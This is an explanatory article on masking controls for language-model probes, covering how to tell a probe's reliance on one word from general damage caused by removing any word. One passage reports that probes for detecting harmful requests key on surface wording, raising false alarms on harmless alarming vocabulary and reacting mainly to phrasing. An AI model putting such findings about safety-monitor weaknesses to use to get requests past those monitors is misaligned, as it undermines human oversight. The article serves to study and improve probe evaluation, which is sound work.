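# Masking controls in classification probes: telling reliance on one word from general sensitivity to missing words

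## Probes, salient words and the problem with removing a word

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the internal states of a language model. Researchers train probes to find out what information a model carries, and some propose using them to detect harmful requests. A long-standing concern is that a probe with a high score may have learned to detect one telling word instead of the intended property. Researchers can hide that word and see whether accuracy falls, but hiding any word damages a sentence, so a fall is hard to interpret. In a masking control, they repeat the test on the same sentences with a different word hidden and compare the two results.

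### Hidden states and how a probe uses them

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds two updates to each vector. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer:

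$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \text{attention}_{\ell,t} + \text{feed-forward}_{\ell,t}$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ the token's position. Thanks to attention, the hidden state of the last token in a sentence can carry traces of a noun that stood eight words earlier.

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for the property "this sentence describes danger". (The example and its numbers are invented.) She collects 2,000 sentences, half of which describe danger, runs each through the model and stores the hidden state $h$ of the final token at one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe then computes

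$$p(\text{danger}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the researcher measures accuracy on new sentences. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study the middle layers of a network. Similar work on the vectors of single words began a year earlier, according to the review by Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*.

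High accuracy shows that a classifier can predict the label from the hidden states. It is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from the model, because the score also depends on the probe and the dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a probe can succeed by detecting a feature that only correlates with the property, and that later layers may never use the information the probe finds.

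### A danger probe that may only detect "gun"

In the invented dataset, "gun" occurs in 600 of the 1,000 danger sentences ("The man pointed a gun at the cashier") and in 10 of the 1,000 others ("The museum keeps the duke's gun behind glass"). A rule that labels every sentence containing "gun" as "danger" and the rest as "no danger" gets 600 + 990 of the 2,000 sentences right, or 79.5%, though it would miss "The ice gave way beneath the skaters". A rule that also checked for "knife", "bomb" and "fire" might do better.

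A linear probe could easily learn such a rule. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear classifiers recovered a token's identity from its own hidden state with high accuracy in the earliest layers, but less accurately towards the middle of the model. If the hidden states contain a direction that represents "gun", training can put the probe's weight on that direction.

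Real probes for harmful requests closely resemble the invented case. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on requests from the same sources as their training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, mostly exceeded 95%. Similar scores don't prove that the two classifiers use the same cues. A more direct test used harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the probes raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of them.

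The same experiments also show that a researcher can suspect the wrong cue, or identify only part of the right one. Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, correctly classified only 20.6% of one set of these cleaned requests as harmless. After a paraphrase changed the wording around the harmless content, the figure rose to 96.0%. So the probe relied heavily on the phrasing of the request, and it could flag a request that didn't contain the alarming noun.

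Reliance on words can also be partial. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that classify the capabilities a request calls for along three axes. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three axes right on 94% of ordinary test requests, but on only 60% of 220 requests with misleading surface words. A classifier that saw only which words occurred fell from 83% to 39%. The probe evidently used more information than which words occurred. However, the misleading requests may also have been harder in other ways, so the probe's fall from 94% to 60% doesn't show how much it relied on surface words.

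### Why masking one word settles nothing

In the danger probe example, the target word is "gun", the salient word that the researcher suspects the probe relies on. She tests the probe on 200 new danger sentences that contain "gun", and it labels 190 of them (95%) correctly. She then masks the word by replacing it with a mask token, a neutral placeholder, as in "The man pointed a ___ at the cashier". The probe now labels 140 (70%) correctly. The target drop, which is accuracy on intact text minus accuracy with the target word masked, is 25 percentage points.

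A probe that only detected "gun" should have missed nearly all 200 sentences, so this one also uses other cues. It is unclear how much of the 25 points comes from reliance on the word, because masking removed "gun" and also left each sentence with a word missing.

Removing the word took information out of the sentence. The man might now be pointing a camera or a finger, and a careful human judge would also be less sure that anyone is in danger. Losing accuracy here is not a flaw in a probe that takes account of the whole scene.

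Masking the word also made the sentence abnormal. The probe was trained only on hidden states from intact sentences. A placeholder in the middle of a sentence can alter the states of the tokens around it, and the result may be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those used to train the model or the probe. A classifier can fail on such an input regardless of which word is missing.

Two explanations fit the fall from 95% to 70% equally well. One is reliance, meaning that the probe's decision depended on "gun" in particular. The other is generic damage, the part of a drop that comes from perturbing the text at all, whichever word is missing. Testing more sentences of the same kind would measure the drop more precisely but would not distinguish between the two explanations.

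The explanations predict different results if the researcher restores "gun" and masks "cashier" instead. "Cashier" is the control word, another of the sentence's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, rather than function words such as "the"). The sentence again loses some information and contains a placeholder, but "gun" is still there. If reliance on "gun" caused the whole target drop, the probe should still get about 190 sentences right. If generic damage caused it, the number correct should fall to about 140, as before. Results in between are possible, since a probe can rely on "gun" and also do worse when any word is missing. The comparison assumes that masking "cashier" harms the sentence about as much as masking "gun" does, apart from the loss of the specific information that "gun" provides.

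### Where the idea comes from

Researchers erased parts of an input to see what a network depends on before they used the method on probes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to word vectors, the internal units of networks and whole words. They scored a word's importance by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was erased. In networks that classified the sentiment of film reviews, words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had some of the highest scores. Some words had negative scores because the network did better without them, such as "bonehead" in a sentence that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Like the target drop, these scores compare the erased text with the intact text.

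The comparison with random removal comes from work on images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. They replaced small squares of the image with random pixels, starting with the squares the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how fast the classifier's score fell. They then repeated this with the squares in random order. The score should fall faster with a good heatmap than with the random order. On one of their three image collections, a popular type of heatmap did worse than the random order. Without that comparison, the result would have shown only that the score fell as squares were replaced, which happens with almost any ranking.

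In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) state the rule for text, which they credit to Samek and colleagues (2017): if tokens are truly important, masking them should hurt performance more than masking random tokens. This test evaluates a method that ranks every token in the input, and the researcher masks a growing share of those tokens. The control for probes uses the same logic to test whether the probe relies on one suspected word.

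### Control tasks are a different control

Readers who know the probing literature may associate "control" with a different concern, raised by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, that a probe might memorise a label for every word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, give the example that a probe can learn to label "walk" as a verb without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

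To measure this capacity, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained a new probe on the result. Random labels have no linguistic content, so the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang used hidden states from ELMo, a language model of 2018, and the task of naming each word's part of speech:

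| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer of its own | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes perform similarly on the real task, but the larger one memorises arbitrary labels almost as well as it learns real ones, so its score of 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity is still in use. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to measure how readable a concept is at 19 points in a model's training. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticized it in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointing out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task for every word it has seen before. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) cast doubt on the assumption that accuracy on random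 labels reflects the probe alone, because that accuracy dropped substantially in its experiments when the hidden states came from a model with random weights.

A more basic obstacle for the danger probe is that control tasks assign labels to words, while danger is a property of a whole sentence. Belinkov finds it unclear how to extend control tasks to sentence properties. Aduah and Meyer judged them inapplicable to their sentence-level task, classifying news topics, and instead compared their probes with probes on an untrained network.

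A probe can pass a control task and fail a masking control, or the reverse, because control tasks measure what a kind of probe could memorise, while masking measures what one trained probe depends on. A small linear probe that is bad at memorising random labels has high selectivity, so it passes the control task. But if "gun" separates the two classes in the training data, the probe may still put most of its weight on "gun", because a single word takes very little capacity to learn, and it would then fail the masking control. A large probe that can memorise almost anything has poor selectivity. It can still pass the masking control if it is trained on sentences in which no single word gives the answer away, since it may then draw on the whole scene, and masking "gun" may affect its output no more than masking "cashier".

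### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Accuracy on new sentences shows whether a classifier can read the label from the hidden states, if there is a baseline to compare it with, such as a word-counting classifier or a probe on an untrained model. Selectivity also helps where it applies.

The masking comparison is the right tool for testing whether a probe relies on a particular word, but the result applies only to that trained probe. If the danger probe relies on "gun", the hidden states may still contain a richer representation of danger, and a second probe might find it if its training sentences mentioned guns equally often in both classes.

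Neither probe accuracy nor masking can show whether the model uses the property, because the model produces its output without the probe. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value of a property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene in it, for instance by removing the directions that carry a property from its hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. A linear probe on BERT's hidden states was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Yet after they removed that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from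 94.0% to 94.2%. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the point of the intervention.

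## The three conditions and how to read the result

The masking comparison uses one trained probe and three versions of every test sentence: the original, a copy with the target word masked, and a copy with a control word masked. The researcher records the probe's accuracy on each version and compares how far it drops from the original under each mask. The same pair of drops can have several explanations.

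### The procedure step by step

The researcher trains the probe on intact text and doesn't change it afterwards. She also chooses the layer and other settings before she masks anything, so that she can't pick the ones that give the most striking result. Retraining the probe on masked sentences would answer a different question, because the new probe could learn to use whichever cues remain. Madsen and colleagues object to retraining a whole language model after masking for a similar reason, because the retrained model is no longer the one the researcher wanted to explain.

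She next decides whether "guns" and "gunman" count as "gun", then collects new sentences that contain the target word. If a sentence contains the word twice, she masks both occurrences, because one unmasked "gun" might be enough to trigger the probe. The control copy of that sentence then needs two masks as well.

All three versions go through the language model separately. The hidden states stored from the intact sentence can't be reused for the masked versions, because attention spreads the effect of a missing word to other tokens. The probe reads the same layer and position each time.

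The researcher needs to draw the control word at random several times. In "The man pointed a gun at the cashier", the candidates are "man", "pointed" and "cashier", and "pointed" itself hints at danger. With one draw per sentence, the control drop depends partly on how often such words are drawn. The researcher can average over many draws or, in a sentence this short, mask each candidate in turn. Ideally, the control word also resembles the target in frequency and grammatical role. Probes also vary from one training run to the next, and repeating the draw doesn't reduce that variation. Madsen and colleagues ran each of their experiments with five random seeds.

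If $A$ is accuracy and $\bar{A}_{\text{control}}$ is the average over the draws, then

$$\text{target drop} = A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{target}}$$

$$\text{control drop} = A_{\text{intact}} - \bar{A}_{\text{control}}$$

$$\text{excess drop} = \text{target drop} - \text{control drop} = \bar{A}_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{target}}$$

Intact accuracy cancels out of the last line, so the excess drop is the difference in accuracy between the two masked conditions. The researcher still needs the intact condition to tell whether masking lowered accuracy and whether the probe worked before masking.

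Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, applied the same three conditions to a model's choices instead of a probe. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, household-task instructions that used a word such as "microwave" eight times. They measured how strongly the model favoured an action involving that object, such as opening the microwave, when the action wasn't possible. Replacing the word with a neutral one substantially reduced this preference, while replacing an unrelated word that occurred equally often changed it little.

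Yang and colleagues found a suitable control word in only 128 of their 165 cases, so they compared an average over 128 cases with averages over all 165. The 37 cases without a control word may differ from the others. Computing all three averages on only the cases that have a control word avoids this problem.

### A worked example

In an invented example, two danger probes, A and B, read different layers of the same model. A researcher tests both on 200 new danger sentences that contain "gun", and each gets 184 right.

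| | Intact | Target masked | Control masked | Target drop | Control drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 92% | 74% | 89% | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Probe B | 92% | 80% | 81% | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Probe A loses 36 correct answers when "gun" is masked and 6 when another content word is masked. Most of the drop from masking "gun" is therefore specific to that word, as expected if A relies on it. Probe B loses 24 and 22. A researcher who had masked only "gun" would have seen a 12-point drop for B and might well have concluded that B relies on the word too, though somewhat less than A. The control shows that B loses nearly as many correct answers when "gun" is still there.

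Some researchers divide the drop in accuracy by the intact accuracy. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), an effect of 50% means masking halved the probe's accuracy, and a negative effect means accuracy improved. On this measure, probe A's drops are 19.6% and 3.3%. The division makes probes with different starting accuracies easier to compare, but it can't separate reliance from generic damage because it scales both of a probe's drops by the same factor.

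### The possible patterns

Few real results are as clear as A and B. The table lists the main patterns, the interpretation each supports, and the other explanations it leaves open.

| Pattern | Supports | Rival readings |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target drop is large | The probe relies on the target word | Masking the target does more damage to the sentence than masking the control word |
| Both drops are large and about equal | Generic damage | The probe relies on both words; accuracy has hit its lower limit in both conditions |
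| Both drops are small | The probe relies on neither word and tolerates gaps | Other words carry the same information; the probe is so confident that lower scores don't change its labels |
| The control drop is larger | The probe relies more on the other words | The control words are more important to the sentence than the target; the target word points towards the wrong label |
| Accuracy rises when the target is masked | The target word misled the probe | The mask pushes the probe towards one label, which happens to be right for most of the test sentences; chance |

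An excess drop shows that the word has a special role in the probe's decisions. Even the strongest evidence of reliance doesn't show that the probe is faulty, since "gun" is good evidence of danger. Whether the word's role is too large depends on how the probe classifies harmless sentences that mention guns.

Both drops can be large even if the masks removed nothing useful. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which language models had to retrieve information from a text padded with irrelevant filler. At 32,000 tokens, the visible filler did not reduce accuracy, but hiding it while keeping its positions lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points. Lost information can't explain this fall, because the task didn't require the filler. The paper attributes it to long gaps between positions, which were absent from training. Masking one word is a far smaller disturbance,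 and the fall was much smaller in one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Researchers therefore have to measure the control drop separately for each model and each way of masking.

Two small drops are weak evidence that a probe does not rely on the target word. In "He loaded the gun and pulled the trigger", the probe may rely on "gun" when it is present and on "trigger" when "gun" is masked. Madsen and colleagues account for such redundancy when they test rankings of important tokens. They recalculate the ranking after each round of masking, because a token may become important only after another is masked.

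*The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) tested classifiers of posts about mental health. On one dataset, removing the words and leaving only their parts of speech raised a classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 0.037 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.066). The paper attributes the rise to the words having drawn the classifier to irrelevant patterns. As a destructive control, it scrambled the parts of speech as well, and the score of the same type of classifier fell by 0.062. This suggests that not every kind of damage raises the score, but the fall comes from a different dataset, so the two results aren't a matched comparison.

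### When random words matter too

*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) reports two of these patterns with the same text and the same models. The study used recordings of eight people who read a 5,176-word chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a brain scanner. Each word appeared on a screen for half a second, and the scanner took an image every two seconds.

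The researchers ran the chapter through five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, giving each word up to 640 words of context. They then trained linear regressions, which are closely related to linear probes, to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the models' hidden states. They measured fit as the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. For comparison, they measured how well the models predicted the next word of the chapter.

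For each task they ranked the words of the context by their contribution to the prediction, using a method based on gradients. To check the rankings, they replaced the top-ranked words with other words from the chapter, and in a control condition they replaced the same number of randomly chosen words. ("Masking" in this study means substitution, and it affects many words at once.)

In next-word prediction, the result resembled probe A. Replacing the top-ranked words greatly increased the models' error, while replacing random words increased it only slightly. The fit to the brain recordings was more like probe B, falling a lot in every condition, including the random one. Replacing top-ranked words reduced the fit at least as much as replacing random words did, but the difference was statistically significant in only some brain regions.

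Proietti and colleagues conclude that the fit depends on meaning spread across many words, so removing words at random also removes something useful. Without the control, the large fall would have looked like proof that the ranking had found a few critical words. Their conclusion agrees with their other finding that, in the middle and late layers, importance is spread over more words for the brain task than for next-word prediction.

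The fall may instead have occurred because the regressions were trained on hidden states from intact text, which could make text with random substitutions out of distribution. Training new regressions on text with the same substitutions would help to separate the two explanations, because any fall that remained couldn't come from a mismatch between training and testing.

The control condition replaced each word with one of the same part of speech. One of the two top-ranked conditions also preserved part of speech, which makes it the fairer match. The other ignored part of speech and so did extra damage to grammar. The tasks also use different measures, with next-word prediction measured by the percentage increase in error and the brain task by the absolute fall in correlation. It is therefore hard to directly compare "slightly" on one scale with "a lot" on the other, but comparing top-ranked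 with random words within each task avoids this problem.

### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting the control drop is supposed to remove generic damage and leave reliance. It helps to write down the parts of each drop:

$$\text{target drop} = R + G_{\text{target}}$$

$$\text{control drop} = C + G_{\text{control}}$$

$R$ is the loss from missing the specific information in the target word, $C$ is the same for the control word, and the two $G$ terms are generic damage. The excess drop is then

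$$R - C + (G_{\text{target}} - G_{\text{control}})$$

The excess drop equals $R$ only if the control word carries little information about the label and masking either word does about the same generic damage. It understates reliance if the control word is informative, as "pointed" is, and overstates reliance if masking "gun" disrupts the sentence more than masking the control word does.

The formulas also assume that the losses add, which may not be true. Suppose a probe performs well on a sentence with a gap as long as "gun" is there, and performs well without "gun" as long as the sentence is otherwise normal. Masking a control word then doesn't lower its performance. Masking "gun" both removes the word and creates a gap, so performance falls sharply. All of the excess drop looks like reliance on "gun", although part of it comes from the gap.

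A fourth condition, with both words masked, can test whether the losses add. If they do, the combined drop should be close to the sum of the two separate drops. For probe A, that sum is 21 points, which would leave an accuracy of 71%. An accuracy of 60% would mean that masking one word makes masking the other more harmful, at least when measured in percentage points.

Whether two effects add can depend on the scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a work on how people judge statements, explains that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* gives the same warning about memory tests scored by the proportion of correct answers, where transforming the scores can make a difference between differences appear or disappear.

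This problem doesn't affect the direction of a single excess drop. If accuracy is lower with "gun" masked than with control words masked, it stays lower under any rescaling that keeps the order of the two accuracies. The problem can affect the size of the excess drop and comparisons of excess drops between probes.

### Why accuracy can hide reliance

A linear probe computes a score $z = w \cdot h + b$, which is the log-odds of danger, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to danger. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 3 to about 95% and 5 to about 99%. The probe predicts "danger" if the score is above 0, so accuracy depends only on the score's sign, not its size.

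Suppose that masking any word lowers the score of a danger sentence by 2, and that losing "gun" lowers it by a further 2. Generic damage and reliance are now equal in size and the same in every sentence. They also add perfectly. Accuracy still gives three different results, depending on where a sentence starts:

| Intact score | Control masked | Target masked | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
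| 5 | 3 | 1 | Correct in all three conditions |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Wrong only with the target masked |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | Wrong with either word masked |

If all the test sentences were like the one in the top row, both drops would be zero and the probe would seem to ignore "gun". If they were all like the one in the bottom row, both drops would be 100 points and the whole effect would look like generic damage. Only sentences in between show that the probe relies on "gun", although it does so in every row, with an excess drop of 2 in the score.

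The top row is a ceiling effect, which occurs in practice. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compared several language models' answers after hiding either a whole source passage or only the number in it, with a matching control mask for each. Hiding the whole passage did more harm in every model except Gemma 4 31B, which answered everything correctly in every condition. Gemma may not have needed the passage, or the questions may have been too easy to show that it did. Question difficulty did matter for Llama 3.1 70B. With the passage hidden, it got 0 of 30 answers right under the original wording, and all 30 when the question explicitly asked for the missing detail, the unit.

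Accuracy near chance causes the opposite problem. On a test set with equal numbers of danger and harmless sentences, guessing gives 50%. If masking any word already lowers a probe's accuracy to 55%, masking "gun" can lower it only about 5 points further, however much the probe relies on that word. On a test set of danger sentences alone, the lower limit is 0%, because a probe that always answers "no danger" gets every sentence wrong.

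For these reasons the change in log-odds is often a better measure than the change in accuracy. For a linear probe it has a simple form:

$$z_{\text{intact}} - z_{\text{masked}} = w \cdot (h_{\text{intact}} - h_{\text{masked}})$$

The offset $b$ cancels, so the drop measures how far the mask moved the hidden state along the probe's direction. Every sentence contributes, including those whose label stays the same. If "The man pointed a gun at the cashier" scores 3.6 intact and 0.4 without "gun", the target drop is 3.2. If it scores 3.4 without "man", 1.9 without "pointed" and 3.1 without "cashier", these three scores average 2.8 and the control drop is 0.8. The excess drop is 2.4, even though the probe labels all five versions correctly.

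The researcher has to record these scores sentence by sentence. Converting accuracies into log-odds afterwards can't restore the information lost when the threshold was applied. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* demonstrates a related problem in simulations. As more values piled up at the top or bottom of a rating scale, a real difference between two groups shrank towards zero, even after a logit transformation. The confidence intervals also narrowed, so the data seemed to give precise evidence of no difference.

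Log-odds have drawbacks too. A few sentences with extreme scores can dominate the average, so the median is also worth checking. Two probes may have different ranges of scores because training can settle on larger or smaller weights. Comparing them fairly requires dividing by the spread of each probe's scores on intact text. Even in log-odds, the losses may not add, because the hidden state depends on the words in complicated ways. Anyone planning to use the probe as a filter will also want to know how many labels change, which is a reason to report accuracy as well.

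### Sentences without the target word, and results by class

Some test sentences don't contain "gun", so the target condition has nothing to mask in them. Including them in the comparison shrinks the measured target drop. In the original danger dataset, 610 of 2,000 sentences contained the word. Suppose probe A has its 18-point target drop on those 610 sentences, and the researcher leaves the other 1,390 unchanged. The target drop over the whole set is then only 5.5 points. If she masks a control word in all 2,000 sentences and accuracy falls by 3 points, the excess drop is 2.5 points instead of 15.

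She should therefore compute all three accuracies on the sentences that contain the target word. As a separate check, she can mask random content words in the other sentences to measure how much a missing word lowers the probe's accuracy when there is no "gun" to support the label.

The researcher also needs separate results for danger and harmless sentences. If "gun" occurs only in danger sentences, masking it can only change the results for that class, so the control drop has to come from the same class. Suppose she had instead measured control accuracy on an equal mix of danger and harmless sentences and found a fall from 92% to 89%. If a gap in the text makes the probe more likely to answer "danger", accuracy could have risen from 92% to 96% on danger sentences and fallen from 92% to 82% on harmless ones. The control drop for danger sentences would then be −4 points, and probe A's excess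 drop would be 22 points rather than 15.

Pooling the classes can even hide a probe's total reliance on one word. For example, suppose a probe outputs "danger" whenever it detects "gun", and is tested on 100 danger sentences and 100 harmless ones that all contain the word. It classifies every danger sentence correctly and every harmless one incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%. With "gun" masked, it always outputs "no danger", and its accuracy is again 50%. The pooled target drop is zero, although the drop is 100 points for the danger sentences and −100 points for the harmless ones.

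Harmless sentences that contain "gun", such as "The museum keeps the duke's gun behind glass", help test whether a probe relies on that word. If it does, masking "gun" should lower the danger score in both classes, making the probe less accurate on danger sentences and more accurate on harmless ones. A probe that leans towards "no danger" whenever any word is missing would show the same pattern, but it would also show it when control words are masked. The original dataset has only 10 harmless sentences with "gun", too few for a reliable result, so the researcher would have to write or collect more.

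## Choosing the control word

A randomly drawn content word may be informative about the label, and masking it may do more or less generic damage than masking the target word. Researchers can also restrict the draw in different ways. In "The nervous man slowly pointed a gun at the young cashier", where the target is "gun", three of the six candidates are adjectives or adverbs. Requiring a noun, to match "gun", leaves "man" and "cashier", and also requiring a word from the second half of the sentence leaves only "cashier". All three rules are reasonable, but they can produce different control drops.

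### How the two words can differ

The mismatches in the table tend to inflate the excess drop because masking the control word does too little harm. The opposite mismatches tend to make the excess drop too small.

| Property | Mismatch that inflates the excess drop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The target is a noun or verb, the control an adjective or adverb | A sentence usually survives the loss of a modifier |
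| Grammatical role | The target is a subject or object, the control part of an optional phrase | The main clause stays complete |
| Frequency | The control is the more common word | Common words tend to add less information |
| Subword tokens | The control consists of fewer tokens | The mask hides less of the input |
| Position | The control stands where a gap disturbs the probe's hidden state less | Damage depends on place as well as on the word |
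| Predictability | The control is easier to guess from the other words | The context makes up for the loss |
| Dependence | Other tokens take less information from the control | Fewer hidden states change |

Part of speech is fairly easy to match, and it matters. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measured how much a stretch of earlier text helps a model predict later words. Deleting everything except the nouns and verbs removed only 13% of that help. Adjectives and adverbs are therefore likely to be weak controls for "gun", since masking them would probably have little effect anyway. Grammatical role is harder to match, because "gun" is a direct object and few sentences have a second one. The researcher can at least avoid words in phrases the sentence could do without, such as "on Tuesday".

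Frequency is tangled up with other properties. Rare tokens tend to be longer and more often capitalised, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, so its experiments used only lowercase tokens and matched their lengths across frequency bands. Frequency is also a poor guide to predictability. "Trigger" is a fairly rare word, but it is easy to guess in "He loaded the gun and pulled the ___". *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) therefore treats surprisal as a separate measure:

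$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 has a surprisal of 8 bits. The paper's probabilities come from GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words. For a gap in the middle of a sentence, BERT is a better choice because it also uses the words that follow.

The number of tokens in a word depends on the model. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) started from 261 English nouns and, for each model family, kept those represented as a single token. That left 258 for SmolLM2 but 182 for Phi-3.5-mini. A control word with the same number of tokens as "gun" in one model may have twice as many as "gun" in another.

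The control word's position can bias the result in either direction. In a model that reads from left to right, masking a word can change the hidden states only at that word and after it. If every word of "The man pointed a gun at the cashier" is one token, six tokens follow "man", three follow "gun" and none follow "cashier". But if the probe reads the final token, masking "cashier" replaces the token it reads, and the control drop may be large for a reason unrelated to danger. Ending every sentence with a full stop avoids this.

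### Controls that are too easy or too hard

Function words are poor controls because they are too easy to guess when masked. Most readers can fill the gap in "The man pointed a gun at ___ cashier". *Learning Better Masking for Better Language Model Pre-training* (2022) found that BERT had lower losses on masked function words than on other masked words during training. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), removing either function words or content words from nearby text made an older language model less accurate, but beyond about 20 tokens, only removing content words did.

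A word that signals danger makes the comparison too hard. Suppose that all 200 test sentences for probes A and B also contain a word such as "shot" or "wounded", as in "The wounded guard dropped his gun". With "gun" masked, A is 74% accurate and B 80%. The researcher tries three kinds of control word (the new figures are invented, like the old ones):

| Control word masked | Accuracy of A | Excess drop of A | Accuracy of B | Excess drop of B |
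|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function word, such as "the" | 91% | 17 | 91% | 11 |
| Random content word | 89% | 15 | 81% | 1 |
| Danger word, such as "shot" | 78% | 4 | 76% | −4 |

When the control is a function word, both probes appear to rely on "gun", although B loses almost as much accuracy when an ordinary content word is masked. When the control is the danger word "shot", neither probe appears to rely much on "gun". However, probe A's excess drop of 4 means only that masking "gun" lowers its accuracy slightly more than masking "shot" does, and the probe may rely heavily on both words.

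Deleting common function words and punctuation consistently lowered language models' performance in *LLM-Microscope* (2025), so masking a function word isn't always harmless. A function-word control can still be informative as an extra condition, since a large drop from masking "the" would suggest that the probe is very sensitive to missing words.

The researcher can find danger words by counting in the training data. "Gun" occurs in 600 of the 1,000 danger sentences and 10 of the others, a ratio of 60. If "shot" occurs in 90 danger sentences and 6 others, its ratio is 15, while "cashier", with 12 and 10, has a ratio of 1.2. She might flag every word with a ratio above 2 or below 1/2. The lower limit is needed because some words are evidence for the other label. In "The museum displays the gun that killed the duke", masking "museum" may make the probe more confident of danger. The control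 drop is then negative, which inflates the excess drop.

A researcher shouldn't choose control words because their removal affects the probe least. That would guarantee a small control drop, so almost any target word would show an excess drop.

Flagged words can stay in the random control if she also reports the result without them. In the earlier log-odds example, the control drop of 0.8 is the average for "man", "pointed" and "cashier". Without "pointed", the average falls to 0.35 and the excess drop rises from 2.4 to 2.85. The excess drop of 2.4 is relative to an ordinary content word in the same sentence, while 2.85 is closer to the loss from missing "gun" itself.

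Other forms of the target word need a separate check. In passages described in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), hiding only the exact answer left another form of it visible on about a third of items. For example, "Catholicism" also appeared as "Catholic", and "BBC" as "British Broadcasting Corporation". The remedy was to search for possible variants and then read the list, because automatic matching also linked "Intel" to "interface". For the danger probe, "firearm" elsewhere in the sentence can supply much the same information as a masked "gun". This also makes "firearm" a bad control word, since masking it removes that information.

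### The same words in a different place

Masking control words can do serious damage even if they are irrelevant to the task. In an experiment in *Positions Are Not Facts*, Llama 3.2 3B had to report the label on an envelope. The text also contained a 127-token note about a seal, a cover and a folder, which gave no hint of the answer. The researchers hid parts of the text by blocking attention to them after the model had processed the whole text. They asked the model 240 questions and told it to answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't determine the value.

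| Hidden from the model | Correct answers out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 146 |
| First 31 tokens of the note | 8 |
| 31 tokens in the middle of the note | 163 |
| 31 tokens at the end of the note | 149 |
| The whole note | 39 |

All the errors were "UNKNOWN". Hiding the whole note did less harm than hiding its first quarter, so the number of hidden tokens can't explain the damage.

The three windows differ in wording and in where they cut off a sentence, so position may not be the only cause. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up test on two identical 31-token passages 84 tokens apart, available because the note repeats the same two sentences six times. Hiding the earlier copy left 8 correct answers, and hiding the later copy left 146. Wording can't account for this difference of 57.5 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 65.4). However, the model had already computed different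 hidden states for the two copies because different text came before each, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of position numbers.

The choice of window would have changed the conclusion of a masking comparison. The study also hid an old record that the envelope question didn't require, which raised the score from 146 to 199. The excess drop, which is the score under each control minus 199, is −191 answers with the early window, −36 with the middle one and −50 with the late one. With only the early window, hiding the record would seem to help far more than it did. The problem is visible when the early control is compared with the score with nothing hidden, because the control itself lowered the score by 138 answers.

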